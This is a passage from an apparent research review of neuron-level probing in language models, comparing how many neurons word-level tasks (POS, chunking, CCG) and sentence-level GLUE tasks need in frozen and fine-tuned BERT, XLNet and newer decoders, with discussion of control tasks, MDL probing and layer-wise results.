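In *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, Matton and de Oliveira (2019) trained the same kind of linear classifier on the last-layer [CLS] vector of frozen and fine-tuned BERT. They used three datasets, IMDB (positive or negative movie reviews), AG-news (four news topics) and DBpedia (14 categories of encyclopedia entry). They chose neurons greedily, starting with the one that gave the best accuracy on held-out parts of the training data, then repeatedly adding the one that helped most. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and K is the number of classes.

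| Dataset | K | Best 1: frozen | Best 1: fine-tuned | Best 5: frozen | Best 5: fine-tuned | Best K: fine-tuned | All 768: frozen | All 768: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 67.0 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| AG-news | 4 | 43.5 | 83.6 | 70.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.4 | 94.7 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 17.7 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

After fine-tuning, five neurons are enough for all three tasks by Dalvi and colleagues' 97% rule, and one is enough for IMDB. With five neurons, the frozen model reaches only 88%, 78% and 54% of its own full score. Both versions have twelve layers, and the classifier uses the last one in each, so depth alone doesn't explain why so few neurons are enough after fine-tuning.

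Under the assumptions of the worked example, an accuracy of 67.0% corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, and 93.7% to a gap of about 3.1. Fine-tuning also produces many good neurons. About 7% of the 768, or some 54 neurons, each exceed 93% on IMDB. Combining them hardly helps, since the full vector does no better than the best neuron. These neurons evidently share most of their errors, probably because they all reflect the model's answer even when it is wrong.

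Matton and de Oliveira also broke the vectors down into directions, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Fine-tuning increased the share of variation explained by the first direction for IMDB, the first four for AG-news and the first 13 for DBpedia. The K − 1 argument predicts 1, 3 and 13. Matton and de Oliveira suggest that the vectors take on roughly as many dimensions as there are classes, but say they didn't test this.

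The [CLS] vector from frozen BERT works poorly for harder tasks, however. In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) froze BERT and trained two new layers on top of the [CLS] vector. Accuracy on MNLI was 54.5%, compared with 83.2% after full fine-tuning, and the correlation on STS-B was 19.7, compared with 88.8. Fine-tuning must therefore add information that [CLS] lacks, as well as concentrate the information it already has. Comparing [CLS] before and after fine-tuning doesn't separate these two effects.

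### Does more training data mean fewer neurons?

In Dalvi and colleagues' results, the sentence tasks with large fine-tuning datasets needed fewer neurons than those with small ones, although they don't discuss this. In BERT, the four tasks with more than 60,000 training examples needed 10 to 40 neurons, and the three with fewer than 6,000 needed 190 to 320. In XLNet, the large tasks needed 20 to 90 and the small ones 170 to 400. If the counts were assigned to tasks at random, the three small tasks would have the three highest counts in a given model only 1 time in 35.

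This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning concentrates the information needed for the answer in a few neurons. With the same number of passes over the data, MNLI gets about 158 times as many training updates as RTE. Within each group, though, the order doesn't follow dataset size. STS-B needs more neurons than MRPC despite having more examples, and QQP needs fewer than MNLI despite having slightly less data.

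The small tasks also differ from the large ones in other ways. STS-B requires a numerical score, which a few neurons may predict less easily than a choice between two classes. RTE is hard for BERT however many neurons the probe uses, so the model may not encode the answer clearly in any small group of neurons. Most importantly, the probe that ranks the neurons is trained on the same small datasets. For RTE, it must learn weights for 9,984 neurons from fewer than 2,500 examples, so many of those weights probably reflect chance. A poor ranking can make a task appear to need more neurons, even if a few contain the answer.

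Two later studies searched for good neurons without ranking them by probe weights. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five binary GLUE tasks, four times each. They then tested each neuron in the last layer on its own, predicting one class when its value was above a threshold and the other when it was below.

Fukuhata and Kano instead kept BERT's trained output layer and set all its inputs to zero except two or three neurons of the last [CLS] vector. They tried many random sets of neurons, chose the best on one part of the data and tested it on another. The table shows the share of its full score that each fine-tuned BERT kept with only the best single neuron or pair, next to Dalvi and colleagues' counts.

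| Task | Training examples | Minimal set (Dalvi and colleagues) | Kept by best single neuron (Rudman and colleagues) | Kept by best pair (Fukuhata and Kano) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 30 | not tested | 90% |
| QQP | 364,000 | 10 | 97% | 99% |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 40 | 99% | 99% |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 30 | 99% | 99% |
| STS-B | 5,700 | 290 | not tested | 97% |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 190 | 95% | 98% |
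| RTE | 2,500 | 320 | 101% | 97% |

Two neurons do nearly as well as the full vector on all three small tasks, so on this evidence the tasks don't need hundreds of neurons. The training-size pattern is probably due more to the ranking than to the model. RTE remains uncertain because Rudman and colleagues got only 61.0% on it with the full vector, which one neuron can match fairly easily. They also report the best of 768 results, which favors neurons that score well by chance on a small dataset.

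MNLI has the most training data but the worst result. It has three classes, so it needs two directions, and a pair of neurons works only if the two respond to different enough things. The search may also have been too short. The best of 75 random sets of three neurons scored 71.2%, and the best of 752 scored 78.8%. Fukuhata and Kano tried 75,202 such sets for the smallest tasks, a thousandth of all possible ones, but only 752 for MNLI.

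Dropout could also encourage copies, because it randomly switches off some neurons during training, which discourages the output layer from relying on any one of them. Fukuhata and Kano fine-tuned BERT on MRPC with and without dropout. Slightly more pairs of neurons worked well with it, but many also worked well without it, so dropout isn't the main cause.

Fine-tuning also makes some neurons vary much more. Rudman and colleagues counted the neurons whose variance was at least five times the average. Frozen BERT had two, while the fine-tuned versions had 62 between them, and the largest variance rose from 0.10 to 4.87 on average. The best single neuron was usually among the few percent with the highest variance. Pushing two classes apart would raise the variance of the neurons that carry the answer. But the most variable neuron was often not the best. On QNLI, BERT's most variable neuron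 scored 69.7%, while its fifth most variable came within 1% of the full model's score.

Depth still matters within a fine-tuned model. Fukuhata and Kano also fed pairs of [CLS] neurons from lower layers into the final output layer. On SST-2, QQP, MRPC and STS-B, pairs from layer 11 did about as well as pairs from layer 12, but on MNLI, QNLI and RTE they did significantly worse. On STS-B, performance dropped sharply only between layers 5 and 4. So the model does compute the answer over several layers, as Dalvi and colleagues suggest, but fine-tuning has adjusted those layers to produce it.

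### Does fine-tuning concentrate everything?

If fine-tuning simply compressed the whole model, part-of-speech (POS) tagging should also take fewer neurons after training on a sentence-level task. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six GLUE tasks and then trained POS probes on the fine-tuned models. They ranked each model's neurons and retrained the probe on either the top or the bottom 5%, about 500 neurons. The table gives POS accuracy in percent for four of the tasks.

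| Fine-tuned on | BERT: top | BERT: bottom | RoBERTa: top | RoBERTa: bottom | XLNet: top | XLNet: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen) | 96.0 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| STS-B | 95.9 | 94.6 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 95.1 | 88.1 |
| SST-2 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.6 | 60.4 | 95.0 | 35.2 |
| MNLI | 95.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 84.8 | 94.9 | 41.1 |
| QNLI | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 84.3 | 94.7 | 10.3 |

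Fine-tuning hardly changes the word-level information in BERT. A probe can still tag parts of speech well using even the lowest-ranked neurons, so the information remains widely spread. In XLNet and RoBERTa, the highest-ranked neurons lose little of this information, but the lowest-ranked ones can lose a great deal. These two models keep word-level information mainly in the lower layers and lose much of it in the higher ones. In all three models, the answer to the sentence-level task can become concentrated in a few neurons while a probe can still recover word-level information.

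The models differ similarly across layers. After fine-tuning on most tasks, BERT keeps its accuracy on POS tagging and chunking up to about layer 9, whereas XLNet and RoBERTa begin to lose accuracy around layer 5. The paper concludes that STS-B, RTE and MRPC make more use of linguistic information, because more of it remains in the upper layers after fine-tuning on those tasks. But these three tasks also have the least training data, and fewer updates would preserve more of the original model whatever the task required.

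Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) likewise found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that BERT keeps most of its linguistic information after fine-tuning. A part-of-speech probe's score fell by only 0.17 points from 97.53 after fine-tuning on MNLI, while a probe on the embedding layer alone scored 8.99 points lower. The largest loss after MNLI was 2.18 points, in labeling the phrases of a parse.

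To see where fine-tuning had changed BERT, Merchant and colleagues compared the similarities between pairs of tokens in the frozen and fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning on MNLI, most of the change was near the top, and the correlation between the two sets of similarities was still 0.84 at layer 11. Freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning didn't significantly reduce MNLI accuracy unless the last two layers were frozen as well. Two trainable layers are apparently enough to turn frozen BERT's features into an MNLI answer.

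Merchant and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to parse sentences by linking each word to the word it depends on. This changed the model from layers 4 and 5 upward, reaching much lower layers than fine-tuning on MNLI did. Fine-tuning for a word-level task can therefore change BERT at least as much as fine-tuning for a sentence-level task.

Some of what looks like new knowledge after fine-tuning is information the model already had, moved to a different place. In Mosbach and colleagues' swapped-word test, fine-tuning improved results by 4.7 points with the [CLS] vector but only 1.5 points with averaged word vectors, which already contained most of the evidence. They also put BERT's original word-prediction layer back on top of fine-tuned models. It predicted hidden words less well than before fine-tuning, mostly because of changes in the last layers.

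### Fine-tuning on word-level labels

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, come closest to treating both kinds of task alike. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on POS tagging, labeling the grammatical link between two words, two tasks about the meaning of prepositions, and sorting questions into 50 types from the [CLS] vector. They then used an algorithm to divide the last layer's vectors into non-overlapping clusters, each with only one label. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels.

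In the smallest BERT, which has two layers of 128 neurons each, fine-tuning reduced the number of part-of-speech clusters from 3,936 to 20 and the number of question-type clusters from 399 to 51. It thus groups words with the same tag much as it groups sentences with the same label. In BERT-base, the word-level labels were already separable before fine-tuning, but training still moved them further apart.

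The effect is specific to the labels in the training data. For one of the preposition tasks, fine-tuning BERT-base on the task itself increased the distance from each of the 40 labels to its nearest neighbor, by 5.29 on average. Fine-tuning on POS tagging instead reduced the distance for all 40 labels, by 1.68 on average, and accuracy on the preposition task fell from 87.8% to 83.2%. POS tagging gives all prepositions the same tag, so training on it pulls together words that the model must distinguish in the preposition task.

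The drop in the number of clusters overstates how much easier a task becomes on new text. In the smallest model, the number fell almost 200-fold, but POS accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. Zhou and Srikumar also found that fine-tuning made the arrangement of labels in the training data less similar to that in the test data. They didn't count neurons, so it is unknown whether POS tagging would still need hundreds of them after fine-tuning.

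### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would count the neurons that word-level and sentence-level tasks each need, in both frozen and fine-tuned models. The predictions in the table assume BERT-base and a task with few labels, such as SST-2 for sentences or chunking for words.

| Model and task | Result so far | If depth filters features | If fine-tuning concentrates the answer |
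|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, word-level | 290 to 750 neurons | hundreds | hundreds |
| Fine-tuned, sentence-level | 10 to 320 neurons | tens | tens |
| Frozen, sentence-level | more than 5 in the last layer, on three other tasks | tens | hundreds |
| Fine-tuned on the same word-level task | no count | hundreds | tens |

Chunking would be an especially useful word-level task to test. It currently has the highest neuron count, 750, but only 22 labels, so a fine-tuned output layer can use at most 21 directions. A large drop in the neuron count after fine-tuning would be hard to explain by depth, because the frozen and fine-tuned models have the same number of layers.

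The probe, the ranking method and the amount of probe training data would have to be the same in all four cases, and each neuron count should be relative to that model's own full score. For sentence-level tasks, the probe should take averaged word vectors as input as well as [CLS], since frozen [CLS] may lack the information the task needs. However, averaging can dilute evidence that comes from only one or two words.

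Experiments should also vary the amount of fine-tuning data while keeping the probe's training data fixed. For example, one could fine-tune BERT on 2,500, 25,000 and 250,000 MNLI pairs but always train the probe on the same separate 50,000 pairs. If the probe needed fewer neurons as the fine-tuning set grew, the pattern in Dalvi and colleagues' results would reflect a real change in the model. If it needed about 30 neurons every time, the high counts for RTE, MRPC and STS-B would more likely come from ranking neurons with too little data.

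## Why do word-level tasks need more neurons?

Fine-tuning can explain why sentence-level tasks need so few neurons, but not why a probe needs hundreds to tag words in a frozen BERT. There are three possible explanations: the neurons have to store knowledge about every word, word-level tasks have more labels to tell apart, or the probe uses the extra neurons to memorize which word takes which tag. The number of labels is the best supported explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because chunking has the fewest labels of the four word-level tasks and needs the most neurons. How much a label depends on context seems to matter too.

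### Storing knowledge about every word

Dalvi and colleagues suggest that word-level tasks need much more capacity because the model has "to store the knowledge for all of the words". They offer this as one possible reason but don't test it.

The size of BERT's vocabulary does not easily explain why word-level tasks need more neurons. BERT's weights store the information about all 30,000 vocabulary entries, while its neurons hold the vector of one word at a time. Fifteen neurons that are either on or off are enough to tell the entries apart, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768.

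A weaker version is more plausible. Nouns are varied, and different neurons might carry the evidence for different nouns. A probe would then need many neurons to cover all nouns, even if a few were enough for any one of them.

Durrani and colleagues found some evidence for this weaker version by counting the neurons that their ranking selects for each label. The ranking selected few neurons for the particle "to" and for interjections in every model they tested, but many for plural proper nouns. In semantic tagging, it selected fewer for comparisons like "as tall as you" than for organizations. They conclude that closed-class words, which belong to small fixed groups, need fewer neurons than words with several meanings, such as nouns and adjectives.

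Besides the number of words a label covers, its ambiguity and frequency may affect how many neurons it needs. The tag for "to" covers a single word, so it involves no ambiguity. Interjections are very rare in newspaper text, and few examples of a label give a probe little basis for putting weight on many neurons. Plural proper nouns are easy to confuse with singular proper nouns and ordinary plurals. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for example, one probe often labeled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun.

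Labels can share neurons, so a task may need fewer neurons than the sum of its labels' counts. XLNet uses far fewer neurons per label than BERT, but both need about 400 for part-of-speech (POS) tagging as a whole. Labels in BERT share many of their neurons, while those in XLNet mostly have their own.

Comparing POS tagging with chunking counts against both versions of the storage explanation. Both datasets consist of *Wall Street Journal* text, so the two tasks require information about much the same words. Yet BERT's minimal set is 290 neurons for POS tagging and 750 for chunking.

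### More labels mean more distinctions

A linear classifier for K labels uses at most K − 1 directions, which means up to 43 for POS tagging with 44 tags but only one for a two-label task. It can often use fewer. For example, six neurons that are either on or off have 64 possible combinations, enough to give each tag its own. But real neurons are noisy, and the probe predicts the correct tag only if it gets all six yes-or-no distinctions right.

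In the worked example from the discussion of fine-tuning, each neuron's average differed between two classes by one standard deviation, and ten such neurons classified 94% of examples correctly. Classifying 94% of words correctly with six distinctions requires getting each distinction right about 99% of the time, which takes 22 neurons per distinction, or 132 in total if the distinctions don't share neurons. The table compares this calculation with BERT's minimal sets under the 97% rule.

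| Task | Labels | Yes-or-no distinctions | Neurons in the example | BERT's minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-label sentence tasks | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 to 320 |
| Chunking | 22 | 5 | 105 | 750 |
| POS | 44 | 6 | 132 | 290 |
| SEM | 73 | 7 | 161 | 330 |
| CCG | 1,272 | 11 | 297 | 330 |

The example treats all labels as equally common and all noise as independent, so the exact numbers mean little. But it does show that going from two labels to a few dozen can raise the neuron count more than tenfold, while going from 44 to 1,272 only about doubles it.

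The best test is to keep the same words and use fewer labels. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues came close to this by studying grammatical attributes such as tense and number, which have only a few values. They found that about 35 neurons in multilingual BERT were enough for these attributes, and that 50 gave nearly as high accuracy as the full vector. Because these attributes are also properties of individual words, the result favors the explanation that word-level tasks need more neurons because they have more labels, over the explanation that word-level information takes more neurons to store.

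FastText needed only about ten neurons in the same test. It gives each word one fixed vector, so it is closer than BERT to a pure store of word knowledge. If storing word knowledge took many neurons, fastText should have needed at least as many as BERT.

The figure of 35 may be somewhat low. Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian probe used in this test memorizes more than a linear probe does. Each attribute also applies to only some words, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues excluded some function words by leaving out values with fewer than 100 distinct words.

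Fan and colleagues' linear probes also suggest that the number of labels matters. Probes trained for a single part of speech did well with 30 to 50 neurons, about as many as some two-label sentence-level tasks need, although probes using random neurons also did fairly well.

The reverse test is a sentence-level task with many labels. In Matton and de Oliveira's experiment on frozen BERT, the five best neurons kept a smaller share of the full score as the number of classes rose from two to fourteen. This also favors the label explanation, although the three datasets differ in other ways. The drop disappeared after fine-tuning, so the number of labels may matter much less once training has adapted the neurons to those labels.

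### Why chunking doesn't fit

The number of labels alone doesn't determine how many neurons a word-level task needs. Chunking has the fewest labels of the four tasks and CCG tagging has by far the most, but under the 97% rule chunking needs more than twice as many neurons as CCG. Under Durrani and colleagues' stricter limit, CCG needs the most, but chunking still needs more than twice as many as POS or SEM tagging.

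The ranking method doesn't explain this result. Selecting neurons label by label probably enlarges the sets for tasks with many labels, but it should inflate the count more for POS tagging than for chunking, which has half as many labels. The 750 neurons for chunking amount to 34 per label, compared with fewer than seven per label for POS tagging. CCG has only about one neuron for every four labels, so its labels must share neurons heavily.

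Dalvi and colleagues observe that the more complex word-level tasks need more neurons, and this fits chunking better. A chunk label depends heavily on the surrounding words. For example, "capital" begins a noun phrase in "capital is scarce" but continues one in "the capital". In Liu and colleagues' tests, vectors that ignore context did far worse on chunking than on POS tagging. A probe may need more neurons when it has to combine many weak clues from neighboring words than when the word alone is almost enough to determine the label.

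A task can require hundreds of neurons even when the information it needs has only a few dimensions. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang made a linear probe reduce each vector from ELMo's first layer to ten numbers, each a weighted sum of the layer's 1,024 neurons, before choosing among 45 POS tags. Accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 97.0%. By contrast, Durrani and colleagues needed 368 individual neurons from ELMo to come within about half a point of the full probe's accuracy. Much of the neuron count for POS tagging is therefore due to a few useful directions being spread across many neurons.

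### Does the probe memorize words?

A probe could also tag words by memorizing each word's usual tag. It might then need many neurons just to tell the words apart. Control tasks, which give each word a random label, test how well a probe can memorize labels this way.

Suppose the training text contains "the dog barked" and "the cat slept". A control task might randomly label "the" as a verb, "dog" as a preposition and "slept" as a determiner. In a new sentence, "the dog slept", the correct answers are verb, preposition and determiner. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorize each word's label.

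Durrani and colleagues measured selectivity in BERT with all 9,984 neurons and with the minimal sets found under their stricter limit. Selectivity is accuracy on the task minus accuracy on random labels. The table gives accuracies in percent and selectivity in percentage points. The accuracies on random labels are calculated from the other two figures.

| Task | Neurons | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
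|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | all | 96.0 | 81.6 | 14.5 |
| POS | 400 | 95.9 | 64.2 | 31.7 |
| SEM | all | 92.1 | 86.3 | 5.8 |
| SEM | 400 | 92.1 | 65.0 | 27.2 |
| Chunking | all | 95.0 | 78.7 | 16.3 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 95.0 | 65.8 | 29.2 |
| CCG | all | 92.2 | 84.8 | 7.3 |
| CCG | 1,500 | 92.4 | 77.3 | 15.1 |

For POS tagging, reducing the input to 400 neurons lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 17 points on the random ones, so the other neurons help the probe memorize but hardly help it tag. This is evidence against memorization as the main reason for the size of the minimal set, because a probe that tagged mostly from memory should have lost accuracy on both tasks.

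Memorization could still contribute. A probe with 400 neurons gets 64% of the random labels right, partly because a few very common words make up much of any text. For CCG, the probe memorizes well even with the selected neurons. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low selectivity leaves it unclear what a probe has used, so the CCG result doesn't prove that the probe relies on memorization.

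Researchers also disagree about what control tasks measure. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random POS labels. By the usual reasoning this makes it a poor probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. The random labels depend on the word's identity, and the word's vector contains information about that identity. The rise in selectivity with 400 neurons could mean that the smaller probe has less room to memorize, or that the selected neurons contain less information about the word's identity.

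In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise another objection to control tasks, arguing that memorizing words is a normal part of knowing a language, so researchers shouldn't prefer probes that are bad at it. Control tasks also remove ambiguity by giving a word like "love" the same random label everywhere, even though it can be a noun or a verb.

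Pimentel and colleagues instead asked how much BERT's vector reveals beyond the word itself. They measured this as

gain = H(T | word) − H(T | BERT vector)

where H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the tag T. They estimated each term with the best of 50 neural-network probes, and used fastText vectors to represent the word without its context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits at the start, 0.39 given the fastText vector and 0.23 given the vector from multilingual BERT. Only in five of the eleven languages tested did BERT's vector reveal more than fastText's.

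In theory the gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector also identifies the word, so the negative estimates for some languages come from the difficulty of training the probes. Still, a word's part of speech evidently depends mostly on which word it is. Yet POS tagging has the smallest minimal set of neurons of BERT's four word-level tasks. If tasks needed neurons mainly for storing or memorizing words, POS tagging should need more of them than the tasks that depend more on context.

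Another kind of control task would show more directly whether a tagging probe uses context. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control with probes on the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes could score well just by recognizing a vector's position in the text, so one control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control. For POS tagging, researchers could shuffle the real tags among occurrences of the same word. A probe that did better on the real tags than on the shuffled ones must be using context, and repeating the test with different numbers of neurons would show how many it needs to do so.

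### How hard the labels are to extract

Pimentel and colleagues also point out that BERT's vectors for a sentence can't contain more information than the sentence itself. But a model can make the information easier to extract. A neuron count is one rough measure of how easy that is, and Voita and Titov (2020) proposed another in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

Imagine that two people both have the word vectors but only one has the labels, and that she sends them to the other in as few bits as possible. They can use a probe to predict the labels, but she has to send the probe too. The total length of the message is

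L = cost of describing the probe − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label yᵢ for vector xᵢ. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and one with a probability of one half costs one bit. Memorizing thousands of words makes the probe itself expensive to describe.

Voita and Titov compared real and random POS labels for about 950,000 words, using ELMo. With the first layer after the embeddings, the real labels took 85,000 bits to encode and the random ones took 470,000. With the embedding layer, their standard probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), presumably because the random labels depend only on the word. But the random labels took more bits, 267,000 against 163,000. So a probe can memorize labels, but the real tags follow a much simpler rule. This is further evidence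 against memorization as the main explanation.

They also measured message lengths for tasks with different numbers of labels. This table shows those lengths divided by the number of items (words, phrases or pairs). All results are for the first layer after the embeddings.

| Task | Labels | Accuracy (%) | Items | Bits per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 48 | 97.8 | 2,070,000 | 0.10 |
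| Phrase type | 30 | 86.4 | 1,852,000 | 0.33 |
| Semantic role | 66 | 91.9 | 599,000 | 0.38 |
| Coreference | 2 | 92.9 | 208,000 | 0.24 |
| Dependency label | 49 | 94.0 | 204,000 | 0.39 |
| Entity type | 18 | 95.0 | 129,000 | 0.21 |

The fairest comparisons are between tasks with similar numbers of items, because each item then makes up a similar share of the probe's loss. Predicting dependency labels, which describe the grammatical link between two words, takes more neurons than coreference decisions, as we would expect if tasks with more labels need more neurons. But predicting phrase types takes over three times as many neurons as predicting parts of speech, despite having fewer labels. Chunking also needs more than twice as many neurons as POS tagging, with half as many labels.

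Message length and neuron count don't have to match, since a simple rule can be spread across many neurons. Durrani and colleagues suggest comparing the two measures and note that they match in one case, part-of-speech (POS) tagging in ELMo, where the layer with the shortest message also contains most of the top-ranked neurons.

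## Does the contrast appear in newer language models?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from BERT, XLNet and other models of their generation. Most newer language models are decoders, which are trained to predict the next token and process each token using only the tokens before it, whereas BERT is an encoder and uses the tokens on both sides. The newer models are also much larger. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers of 3,584 neurons each, about ten times as many in total as BERT-base.

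In newer models, word-level and sentence-level tasks still differ in how many layers they need, but the difference is smaller. The difference in neurons is harder to check, because recent work on how many dimensions a task needs covers only sentence-level tasks. Some of those still need fewer than ten dimensions, while others need hundreds.

### Inflection stays readable while word identity fades

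In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran the same word-level probes on 25 models, from BERT-base to decoders with 8 billion parameters. One probe predicts a word's lexeme, or base form, which is the same for "walk" and "walked". The other predicts its inflection, such as plural or past tense. Predicting inflection is similar to POS tagging, since many POS tags mark number or tense.

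The main probes are linear, and each uses the vector of the word's last subword token from a single layer. The English data are nouns, verbs and adjectives in full sentences. This table gives the percent accuracy at the bottom, middle and top layers of six of the models.

| Model | Inflection: bottom | Inflection: middle | Inflection: top | Lexeme: bottom | Lexeme: middle | Lexeme: top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
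| BERT-base | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 50.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 93.9 | 97.2 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 67.3 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 92.9 | 97.3 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 73.7 | 60.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 94.2 | 97.4 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 86.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.5 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.2 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 74.9 |

Inflection needs only the lower layers in most of the models tested, much as POS tagging did in 2020. Li and Subramani list English accuracies at five evenly spaced depths for 20 models. If the best of a model's five accuracies is the reference for Dalvi and colleagues' 99% rule, 18 models meet the rule a quarter of the way up. The other two, GPT-2 Small and a small decoder called Goldfish, meet it halfway up. These depths are relative, since a quarter of the way up is layer 3 in BERT-base but layer 8 in Llama.

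Word identity fades most in the two encoders in the table. In the large decoders it fades less, and unevenly. Llama's lexeme accuracy rises back to 81.6% three quarters of the way up the layers, then drops to 74.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B's peaks at 95.2% a quarter of the way up. The loss also varies by language. Averaged over models, lexeme accuracy in Turkish falls from about 95% to 25%, while in Russian and Chinese it stays between 60% and 80% in the later layers.

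The drop in lexeme accuracy is evidence against the idea that word-level tasks need many neurons because the model must store information about every word. In BERT-base, the lexeme probe loses 35 points of accuracy from the bottom layer to the top, while the inflection probe is slightly more accurate at the top than at the bottom. If the inflection probe worked mainly by identifying the word and recalling its form, it should have lost accuracy too.

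Selectivity shows the same pattern. For inflection in BERT-base, it rises from 34.8 to 60.9 points as accuracy on random labels falls from 58.6% to 34.2%. In Llama, it rises from 4.1 to 49.7 points as accuracy on random labels falls from 87.1% to 46.5%. A probe at the bottom of Llama can memorize most random labels, so its 91.2% accuracy on inflection is weak evidence that the vectors represent inflection. The scores from higher layers are better evidence.

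Selectivity is less informative for lexemes because the task almost guarantees a low value. A probe succeeds on random labels by recognizing the word, which is also how it finds the lexeme. The two tasks differ mainly in that "walk" and "walked" share a lexeme label but usually have different random labels. Li and Subramani instead take the low values to mean that surface correlations drive most of the early accuracy. They describe selectivity as close to zero, although their results range from about zero to 18 points, and BERT-base scores between 9 and 13.

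There are also far more lexemes than inflections, and rare words cause many of the errors, so Li and Subramani caution that the greater difficulty of predicting lexemes could explain part of the gap between the two tasks. But the number of labels is the same at every layer, so it can't by itself explain why lexeme accuracy falls with depth. It could still exaggerate the fall, because the same loss of detail lowers accuracy more when there are many labels.

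### Sentence tasks often do best halfway up

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of layers for whole texts in *Layer by Layer*. They took vectors from every layer of several models, including BERT, the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which processes text step by step without attention. They scored each layer on 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings (single vectors that each represent a text). Ten tasks involve classifying texts, nine involve rating how similar two sentences are, and the rest involve clustering texts, reranking search results or deciding whether two texts match. The models were not fine-tuned on these tasks.

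On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway up. Skean and colleagues plot BERT's average score at each layer but don't give the values or identify the best layer. They do report that the pattern holds in every architecture they tested. This conflicts with the idea that sentence-level tasks need BERT's top layers. The models in the 2020 experiment had learned their tasks through the last layer's [CLS] vector. Without that training, BERT's last layer has no special advantage. Ma and colleagues found the same for averaged vectors from frozen BERT.

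Some of the improvement comes from choosing the best of many layers. Even if all layers were equally good, the highest-scoring of a dozen or more would usually beat the last one slightly by chance. That could explain many of the small gains, but it is very unlikely to explain a gain of 16%.

The best layer is also a different measure from the one used in the 2020 test, which was the lowest layer that performed well enough. Word-level tasks in BERT score best near the middle too, in line with the large review of syntax probing, so the two kinds of task look much alike in a frozen model when compared by best layer. The contrast could still hold for the lowest sufficient layer, which *Layer by Layer* doesn't report.

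Dalvi and colleagues suspected that the last layer does worse because it specializes in the pre-training objective, and newer measurements on decoders support this. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) tested how well each layer of six decoders predicts the next token. In all six, the predictions improved with every layer up to the last. But the layer that best predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories was between 40% and 70% of the way up. A middle layer can therefore be the best source of vectors for another task even though the model relies on its later layers to produce text.

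Skean and colleagues attribute the strong changes in the middle layers to next-token training. In Pythia, a text's token vectors become much less diverse in the middle layers, while BERT's stay diverse throughout. Four image models trained in other ways keep improving up to their last layers, but one trained to predict the next patch of an image peaks in the middle. Next-token training may strengthen the effect, but it can't be the only cause, because an intermediate layer also beats the last one in BERT, which doesn't predict the next token.

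A task may also do best with several layers together. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, choose layers one at a time. At each step, they remove from every remaining layer the information already in the chosen layers, then test how well what is left in each layer predicts the remaining error. This selects layers for what they add to the others, whereas Dalvi and colleagues counted the layers that could do a task alone. Batra, Gumber and colleagues report that the best representation is rarely the last layer alone, and that combining layers helps more in deeper models.

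### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Neither study compares two kinds of information under the same conditions, but *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) comes closer. Its main model is DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters, used without further training.

They built about 2,000 pairs of short sentences that have the same sequence of part-of-speech tags but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care".

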